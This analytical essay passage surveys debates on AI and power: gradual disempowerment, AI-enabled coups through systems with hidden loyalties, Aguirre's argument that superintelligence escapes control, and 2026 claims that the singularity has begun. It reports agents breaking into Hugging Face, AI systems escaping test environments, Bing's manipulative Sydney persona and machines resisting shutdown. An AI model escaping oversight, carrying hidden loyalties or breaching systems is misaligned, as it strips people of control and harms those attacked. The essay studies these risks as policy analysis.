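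Altman took a similar position in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He called the coming changes unstoppable, but proposed that large American companies give 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year to a fund owned by all adult citizens. Both men treat the technology as more or less inevitable and the distribution of its benefits as a political choice.

That is a milder determinism than Davis describes, but by the time voters decide how to share the wealth, those who own the technology may have enough influence to stop them. Companies are much easier to tax before they have earned their fortunes and used them to win elections. In 2025, a group of investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind a campaign to elect politicians who favour light regulation of AI.

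O'Sullivan isn't entirely free of determinism either. He writes that "Change is certain, but its direction is not", which is close to what Drexler believed in the 1980s.

### Interested motives and calls for restraint

Even if every executive who talks about superintelligence wants money or eternal life, superintelligence might still be possible and dangerous. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Davis compares futurists to Harold Camping, a preacher who predicted that the world would end in May 2011 and then moved the date to October. But people know Camping was wrong because the world did not end on either date, whatever his motives were.

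An executive's warning about AI is weak evidence of danger, and an outsider's is stronger evidence, because executives have a motive to exaggerate. An AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds like something worth owning. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, which makes it odd that AI companies would exaggerate theirs. But tobacco companies had no similar motive to exaggerate, since telling smokers that cigarettes cause cancer doesn't make cigarettes more useful.

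Many of those who warn about advanced AI are outsiders who want governments to restrain the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely. The Current Affairs article cited Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, as an expert who was minimally concerned about superintelligence, but he has since become one of the best-known people warning about it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in would give the public the say that Winner and O'Sullivan thought was missing.

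The Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Many people who fear extinction supported it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom had several objections, including the burden on the state's AI companies. If fear of superintelligence were mainly a corporate strategy, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed a law based on it.

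A defender of O'Sullivan could reply that companies like vague warnings and dislike enforceable rules. That seems right, and AI companies are also divided internally, since some of their employees have called for a slowdown too. But then his quarrel is with executives who use the warnings to avoid oversight, and many of the people who issue the warnings could be his allies.

Restraint could also concentrate power, as with Joy's inspectors. In a paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour. He called the device a "freedom tag" and said the Orwellian name was intentional. He estimated that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. A ban on superintelligence would probably need much less surveillance, unless it became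 possible to build one on an ordinary laptop. In that case, people might have to choose between the risk from the machines and a government with nearly unlimited power over its citizens.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *The Problem of Superintelligence* (2019), agrees with these critics that most writers on superintelligence leave out politics. But while O'Sullivan concludes that people should stop letting superintelligence dominate the debate, Totschnig thinks a superintelligence would be a political problem. Most writers ask how engineers can fix a machine's goals in advance. Totschnig doubts this is possible, because an intelligent agent can revise its goals as its understanding changes. He also thinks trying to control such a machine could provoke the conflict that control is meant to prevent. He concludes that people should think about how to live with it in one society, as they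 do with other people, whose minds they can't design either.

Totschnig shows that someone can take superintelligence seriously without treating it as a job for engineers alone. But his agreement, like the treaties that European settlers signed, would need something to make the stronger side keep its promises. It also matters who would speak for the human side. If one company owned the machine and handled the negotiations, Davis's complaint about corporations would apply to the founding of the new society.

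### Code that no person wrote

Davis begins by claiming that only human activity makes technology and that human agendas always drive its development. The first claim was already a little too strong in 2021, because programs called compilers have turned programmers' instructions into machine code since the 1950s. It is plainly out of date now that AI systems write most of the new code at some companies, including code for building later AI systems.

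Davis could reply that people built those systems, so whatever they write is still human work. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar move in the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings. If its defenders trace every possible disaster to some human mistake, they can never be wrong, but they also tell nobody how to prevent a disaster. Similarly, if "human activity" includes everything a human-built machine does, Davis's premise would be true even of a superintelligence that had escaped all control.

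The second half holds up better. Managers still decide which products to build, and someone pays for the electricity. But an AI system given a broad task has to choose many intermediate steps, and some may be steps nobody wanted. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to break into Hugging Face, so the company's purposes explain why the agents were running but not why they attacked that target.

Davis doesn't need such a strong premise. To hold companies responsible, he only has to show that they chose to build and run the systems and could have done otherwise. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite without having wanted it, and the law can treat the owner of an AI system in the same way. A court can make the dog's owner pay and order the dog put down, but if nobody could shut down an AI system, holding its makers responsible would not give people back control over it.

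AI-written code also makes the corporate authority Davis worries about harder to check, because a company whose AI systems do most of the programming has less to fear from a walkout. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were able to force the board to bring back their chief executive because the company was worth little without them. On another occasion, they might have used that power to stop him.

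## Gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and who would hold power

Few people can bring back a chief executive by threatening to resign, but most citizens have a weaker form of that power because economies and governments can't run without them. Two arguments published in 2025 are about what could happen if AI takes over enough of the work to end that dependence. In one, humans in general slowly lose influence, while in the other a few humans use AI to seize power over the rest.

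*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence step by step. This would not require any machine to be hostile or become superhuman overnight. Even if every AI system did just what its owner asked, people could still end up with no say over their civilisation.

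### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also influence them by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people, who can pay because someone needs their work too. If AI systems did the work, the money that now goes to workers would go to the systems' owners, and companies would make what those owners wanted or what AI purchasing systems ordered.

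Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs it creates. Firms that require human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that don't. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI might soon take over, so human skills could decline before AI was ready to replace them. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so if the model is right, good wages in the early years don't show that workers are safe.

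People might also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even with a person involved in all of it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a severe one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lays out the severe version as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs and the unemployed can't meet their basic needs. Whether the last step happens depends on politics, because a rich state could easily feed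 everyone if it chose to.

Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas and customs have always needed living followers. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write, select and spread ideas even if no human benefits from them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later AI systems, some of which adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. But companies noticed and now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so the example also shows people correcting a harmful pattern.

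*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral", because it gives people the values they use to govern everything else. The paper says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, which goes beyond what researchers have established. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months, and found no significant effect on polarisation. Such an experiment can't rule out slower effects on a whole society, but it is better evidence than the paper offers for its claim.

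States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of what states have given in return, including public schools and wider voting rights. Even a dictator has to keep the guards content. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue instead of taxes, which political scientists call rentier states, can ignore their citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have the same effect. Drexler raised an early version of this worry when he remarked that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

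### What a state loses when workers earn less

An invented example illustrates the argument about taxes. Suppose a state taxes income from labour and capital at the same rate, *t*, and workers earn 60 percent of all income. Labour's share of the revenue is then

60*t* ÷ (60*t* + 40*t*) = 60 percent.

If the state taxes wages and profits at the same rate and workers' share of income falls to 10 percent, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages also falls to 10 percent. The drop is larger in percentage points if the state taxes wages more heavily. With a rate of 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on profits, the share of revenue from wages falls from 75 percent to 18 percent.

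Workers might be no poorer if their share of income fell from 60 to 10 percent while the economy grew sixfold. But the state would have less to gain from keeping them healthy, skilled and cooperative, because most of its money would come from elsewhere.

As at a mostly automated port, a strike by the few remaining workers could cost the state far more than a tenth of its revenue, so the example does not show that the state could manage without them. Labour's share of income measures what workers earn, which can be very different from what would be lost if they stopped working.

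Governments also have reasons other than revenue to listen to people. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a solid democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil in 1969. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and, in a 2011 paper, reported no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

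Votes and laws could therefore protect people whose work nobody needed. A constitution could entitle every citizen to a share of the income from AI, and judges could enforce that right. But this protection would depend on officials, police and soldiers carrying out what voters and judges decided. Citizens would be wise to secure these rights while they still had economic power.

*Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. It proposes that legislators pass a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. However, this tax would make the state more dependent on AI for revenue. Unless the law gave citizens a firm claim to the money, the tax could help create the rentier state it is meant to prevent.

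### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it can withhold their payments, and they no longer pay taxes that they could withhold in return. If it protects people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they may read and say. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it more vulnerable to AI's influence on their opinions. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of those profits on lobbying for more of it.

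This shows how one loss can lead to others, but institutions can also correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and culture. It eventually lost much of that influence. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and the share is now roughly a quarter of that, largely because doctors, courts and governments turned against smoking. The correction was slow and many smokers died first, but the industry's economic power did not keep growing until nobody could resist it.

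But unlike cigarettes, AI could make a country richer or help it win a war, so a country that limits it might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules requiring human oversight or restricting what AI systems may own to be mostly stopgaps. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) also said in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution.

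### Coups that need fewer people

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, whereas a coup is deliberate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, perhaps even one person, take over a country that now has working checks and balances.

Someone who tries to seize power needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn others. In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators out of the building, and within hours the legislators voted to end martial law.

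If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials, an aspiring dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if 100 people all obey, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all obey is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If AI systems that always obeyed replaced 95 of them, the chance would rise to 0.98⁵, or 90 percent. In reality, one refusal encourages others, and it usually takes more than one to stop a coup, but the example shows that needing many people to cooperate can provide a lot of protection even when each of them is very likely to obey.

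Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people trust. A small group could have sole access to AI systems much more capable than everyone else's. They recommend that developers design AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single group control the most capable ones.

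If AI systems were designed to refuse illegal orders, they might be a better check on coups than people are, since nobody could frighten or bribe them. But thousands of soldiers and officials now decide separately whether to obey, while copies of one system would probably all make the same choice, so one design decision could determine whether a whole army of machines obeys. The few companies that dominate AI today would probably make that decision, or a government would make it for them.

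The remedy also makes it harder to keep control over machines, because a government can't fully command a system that can refuse its orders. A mistaken refusal could be dangerous in an emergency. The system could instead follow a procedure, such as accepting certain orders only if both the president and a court had approved them. People would then still control the machine, but no one person would have full control.

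Armies and police forces still consist almost entirely of people, so the danger of an AI-enabled coup lies mostly in the future. But gradual disempowerment could create that danger. A government might automate its offices and police to save money, without planning a coup, and a later leader would inherit a state that few people could obstruct. Citizens might still protest, but a general strike would achieve little if the economy no longer needed their labor.

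### Whether anyone could keep control of a superintelligence

A dictator who replaced generals with machines would need the machines to keep obeying. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks superintelligent machines would not obey anyone for long. He argues in his 2025 paper *Control Inversion* that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it gives its users less and less power and instead takes power away from people. In his view, the first country or company to build a superintelligence would soon lose control of it, so the race to be first would defeat its own purpose.

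Aguirre thinks people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit what it does, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He distinguishes this from alignment, which is roughly whether the system's goals match people's. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he illustrated the difference with employees who disagree with their chief executive about many things but still do as they are told. Conversely, a superintelligence might treat people well but ignore their instructions.

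He gives three reasons why control would fail. If the machine's aims conflicted with people's, people would face a faster and better strategist. Even if its aims matched theirs, it would think too quickly and deeply for them to direct it meaningfully. Competition would also push companies to hand over decisions and neglect precautions.

To illustrate the problem of speed, he imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. An eight-hour night for the executive lasts 400 hours for the company, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that even well-meaning staff would find ways to work around such a boss, because waiting for each decision would be hopeless. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and has no obvious interest in calling its main goal self-defeating, but he found the analogy "quite persuasive".

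Aguirre's argument is persuasive for a company that tries to run at full speed, but slow institutions do govern fast ones. Parliament may take years to change a banking law, while the banks it regulates make thousands of trades a second. This works because legislators set limits in advance and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. It would work less well against a machine that looked for gaps in the limits, and hardly at all if the people who set them could not understand what the machine was doing. Aguirre accepts that mathematically verified systems, expanded slowly and with extreme care, might remain under control, but he thinks developers would have to reverse almost everything about how they now work. In a later essay series, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he recommends building AI tools for particular purposes instead.

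A coup remains a danger even if Aguirre is right that no one could control a superintelligence for long. A government might control somewhat weaker systems for several years, which would be long enough to cancel elections and arrest the opposition. It could take power from its citizens this way and later lose that power to the machines.

### Will people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and says every feedback effect in them makes the risk worse, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He considers this a form of technological determinism because it assumes that people will keep their present attitudes while their lives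 fall apart.

Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of superintelligence could cause political upheaval before anyone builds one. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He also expects movements for and against AI, very different policies in different countries, and reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel someone is taking away their freedom.

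Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about this, but they do consider protest. They argue that police with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes could also speed up disempowerment. People who grow attached to AI companions may defend them, and countries that come to depend on AI may find it too hard to turn back. A frightened government might respond to riots by automating its police. His argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the struggle.

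Much depends on whether resistance stays strong as people lose influence, as another invented example shows. Let *L* be the share of their original influence that people have lost. Suppose AI takes away 4 percent of the original influence each year, and resistance wins back a tenth of whatever people have lost so far. The yearly change is

0.04 − 0.1*L*,

so the loss stops at 40 percent. But people with less influence may also be worse at resisting. If their resistance weakens in proportion to the influence they have left, the yearly change becomes

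0.04 − 0.1*L*(1 − *L*).

Since *L*(1 − *L*) is never more than a quarter, resistance never wins back more than 2.5 percent a year, and people lose everything after about 47 years. If resistance were twice as strong, the loss would stop at about 28 percent. Resistance could therefore prevent a total loss, but it would have to be strong early on.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains why a response might come late. Governments respond to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, and attend less to slow losses that never become a crisis. People could win relief after each emergency while their long-term influence kept shrinking. But if Jedlička is right about how strongly people will react to AI, the loss may soon become visible.

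### How to tell rule by a few from rule by none

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose their power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many jobs without overturning the economy or the balance of power between countries, though some of its proponents fear that wealth and power will become very concentrated. Amadori and colleagues find that the first two doctrines differ mainly on whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep control of it.

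The classification is useful, but it doesn't separate all the arguments about power. Amadori and colleagues put gradual loss of control under extinction, although its early stages would look much like replacement. The dominance doctrine is mostly about rivalry between states and companies, but Amadori and colleagues note that the winning state might not remain internally stable. A successful coup there would mean that a handful of people had won, rather than the nation.

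Evidence might settle some of this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI systems to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that 82 percent of the pairs had contradictory conclusions. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, less about what is good, and rarely about present facts. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but this suggests that better evidence could change some minds, at least among listeners.

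Kulveit and colleagues want governments to collect statistics such as labour's share of income and the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI. These would help to show that most people were losing influence, but not who was gaining it. Workers' share of income would be just as low if ten owners directed all the machines as if nobody did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar gap because it rates human agency from 0 to 1 without specifying how people share it. A high score could therefore describe a world in which a few people decided everything.

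To find out whether anyone is in charge, investigators would have to look at what happens when people try to change course.

| Event | If a few people rule | If nobody rules |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders a profitable AI system to stop | The system stops and the leader keeps the job | The system continues, or a less cautious leader takes over |
| A new leader with different aims takes office | Policies change | Policies stay much the same |
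| Auditors plant bad advice among an AI system's recommendations | The leader's staff catch it | Everyone follows it |
| An institution tries to work without AI for a week | It copes, at some cost | It can't function, or nobody dares to try |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Policies may stay the same because the new leader likes them, and staff may accept nearly all of an AI system's advice because it is nearly always good. Planting errors in the advice helps with the second problem by showing whether anyone still checks it. The tests would also have to cover important decisions, because an AI system might defer to people only on minor ones.

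Leaders' statements about their own power are much weaker evidence. Someone who controls an AI system may prefer to blame it for an unpopular decision, much as Lanier complained that people treat a credit score as nobody's choice. And a leader who has lost control has a strong reason to hide it.

Who holds power could also change over time. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital won't keep people in power when the economy changes quickly. England's landowners had most of the wealth and political connections at the start of the industrial revolution, but lost power to entrepreneurs as factories became more important than farmland. The owners of today's AI companies might lose power in the same way if AI systems came to make the investments. Tests that showed a few people firmly in charge would therefore need repeating, and the ability to shut a system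 down would matter more than who was giving it orders at the time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have little influence and no realistic way to regain it. Rule by a few people might be easier to reverse than a situation in which no human is in charge, because rulers grow old, quarrel and need allies, and their opponents can bargain with them. But these weaknesses have ended dictatorships partly because rulers depended on other people. If machines enforced a ruler's every order and carried on after the ruler's death, citizens could have as little chance of regaining influence as if no human had ever been in charge.

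## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said the singularity was close or had already begun. If they are right, citizens have little time left to secure their rights while the economy still needs their work.

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
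| 22 July | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "We're now, like, in the singularity" |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "The singularity is here" |
| 22 November | Musk again | Superintelligence has undeniably arrived |

Hassabis made the weakest claim. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that he called today's AI agents a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Musk did not define the singularity either time. In November he was reacting to an unverified mathematical proof, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The article says the AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's reply is a good objection to the claim that machines now surpass people at everything,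 but it matters less for an intelligence explosion, because a system could take over AI research without being able to drive.

### Altman's remark and his 2025 essay

Altman made his remark on a podcast, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He expected the singularity to be "hugely positive" and called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports.

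Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps people do AI research, and said this was different from a system rewriting its own code without them. But the essay already placed humanity past the "event horizon" on the way to superintelligence, as Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes. So in July Altman mainly dropped the explanation of what had and hadn't started, and did not bring the date forward much. He announced no new system that would have made the explanation unnecessary.

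### What Clark told the IMF

Clark made the fullest case, in a lecture to finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. Clark notes that for half a century most countries have needed more and more researchers while each researcher achieved less, and argues that AI can now do part of their work.

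Clark quotes Vinge on runaway progress and on discarding old models of the world, but in that passage he doesn't mention Vinge's next worry, that such machines would not be anyone's tools. He promises almost the reverse, that every human scientist will become "more important and powerful" by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

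Supervising that many experts would be difficult. A scientist who divided an eight-hour day equally among a thousand of them would have 29 seconds for each. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, but then the scientist's power would depend on whether those systems were reliable.

Clark said that people still have control over machines, despite several incidents in which AI systems escaped test environments, but that only a few years remain to put safeguards in place. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* adds that he wanted especially strict human oversight of AI in biological research. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes his singularity as AI development outpacing human control, which would contradict his statement that people still have control. His own text avoids the contradiction because it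 defines the singularity by the speed of progress.

Clark said less about who would benefit. His best-known figure comes from an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which American output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year. He called this outlandish and said it assumed that the technology kept improving. Even if it came true, the total wouldn't show who received the money. If workers' total pay stayed the same in dollars and owners received all the growth, workers' share of national income would fall from about 60 percent to about 42 percent by 2030.

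Clark also suggested that more countries could take part by building data centres. This would bring them some of the income and let them run AI systems domestically, but most would still depend on a few foreign companies for the best chips and models.

Clark has discussed power more directly elsewhere. At a June event recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he asked how to balance individual liberty and collective control once anyone can do what used to require a state, and who should shape an AI system's "personality". Anthropic already decides this for its own AI system, Claude. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, he said in a May lecture at Oxford that it would be better to slow down and give humanity more time, but that commercial and geopolitical rivalry would prevent it. This is close to Vinge's argument that competition makes the singularity unstoppable, though Clark works for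 Anthropic, one of the competitors.

### Faster progress and failed forecasts

If "singularity" just means faster change, there is fairly good evidence of it in AI itself. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering). New models also appear more often, though this is weaker evidence, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, but by 2026 it was releasing a new leading model about every 60 days.

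These measures don't show that science or the economy as a whole has sped up, as Clark predicts both will in the coming years. If AI improves quickly while hospitals, factories and laboratories change at their usual pace, that would only partly meet his definition.

Unpredictability is harder to test. Clark quoted Vinge on discarding old models of the world and then offered a forecast for 2030, so he can't have meant that forecasting is now impossible. Experts still make forecasts, though the pace of AI progress has surprised them. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, moved its timeline forward by five months in November, and one of its founders worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

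### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The claim of an intelligence explosion is the strongest, because it requires AI to improve AI in a continuing loop. Most of the evidence for it comes from the companies where this loop would occur.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per day, compared with Anthropic's early years | 8 times as much in spring 2026, almost 10 times by October | Anthropic |
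| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times in October | Informal polls at Anthropic |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Does well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |

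The figure for research that Claude leads comes from a September post by Anthropic on the pace of AI development and covers work that people still supervised. OpenAI announced its research intern the same month in "Research acceleration", which says that people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

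Code is a poor measure of research, since a researcher must also choose questions and interpret results. One standard economic formula multiplies the two kinds of work together:

research = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same and *a* is one third, eight times as much code yields twice as much research. If *a* is one half, it yields 2.8 times as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried several such models on Anthropic's figures, and all of them put the gain per researcher above two. But he assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

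People's impressions of their own productivity are no more reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Until November, the available findings showed no sustained doubling of the pace of research. In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the document and called it plausible that the speedup had passed a factor of 2.

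Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on models the company had not released. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

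The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

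METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of about 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it learned that AI was mainly helping researchers, not making important contributions on its own.

AI could double the speed of research without the loop sustaining itself. If the factor then stayed at two, progress would be faster but steady, whereas in an explosion better models would keep raising it. The published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, but the last increase came largely from including newer unreleased models, and all three numbers lie within METR's margin of error. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about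 this either.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR's findings make that more plausible than it looked in the summer. But this is one year of data from one company, and other causes probably played a large part at the start of it.

### Replies to Altman

Shivam reports that most of the experts Business Insider asked about Altman's remark in July rejected it. Russell, who made the gorilla comparison, thought that even Altman didn't believe the threshold had been met, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both used "singularity" in Good's sense. METR's later findings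 weaken their case somewhat but don't refute it, because people still direct the research.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the boundary. If so, nobody, including Altman, could have known at the time that Altman's claim was true.

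The economist Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. This is a weak objection to an intelligence explosion, because a company could tell an AI system to build a better one, and that instruction would be enough to keep the cycle of improvement going. Russell's argument about machines that resist being switched off also applies to any machine with an objective, whoever supplied it.

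James Barrat, who has long written about AI's dangers, was the only one to agree with Altman. He took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control". The break-in is evidence about how well people control AI, but they could lose that control without a singularity. The agents did not improve themselves during the break-in, so it does not show that a self-improvement loop has begun.

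Agreeing on a definition of the singularity may not settle whether it has begun. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached different verdicts.

### Two mathematical results and sixteen viruses

Clark's best evidence that AI can extend human power comes from science, including mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the rule

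(*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²)

is easy to undo by subtracting *x*² again. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a rule of the same kind can undo the original.

A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so that the rule can't be reversed. Generations of mathematicians failed to find such a rule, but checking one is much easier because it only requires computing the determinant and substituting the two points. So AI displaced human work in the search, but people chose the question and could still judge the result. For now, this looks more like an extension of human power than a loss of it, though someone who had spent a career on the problem might disagree.

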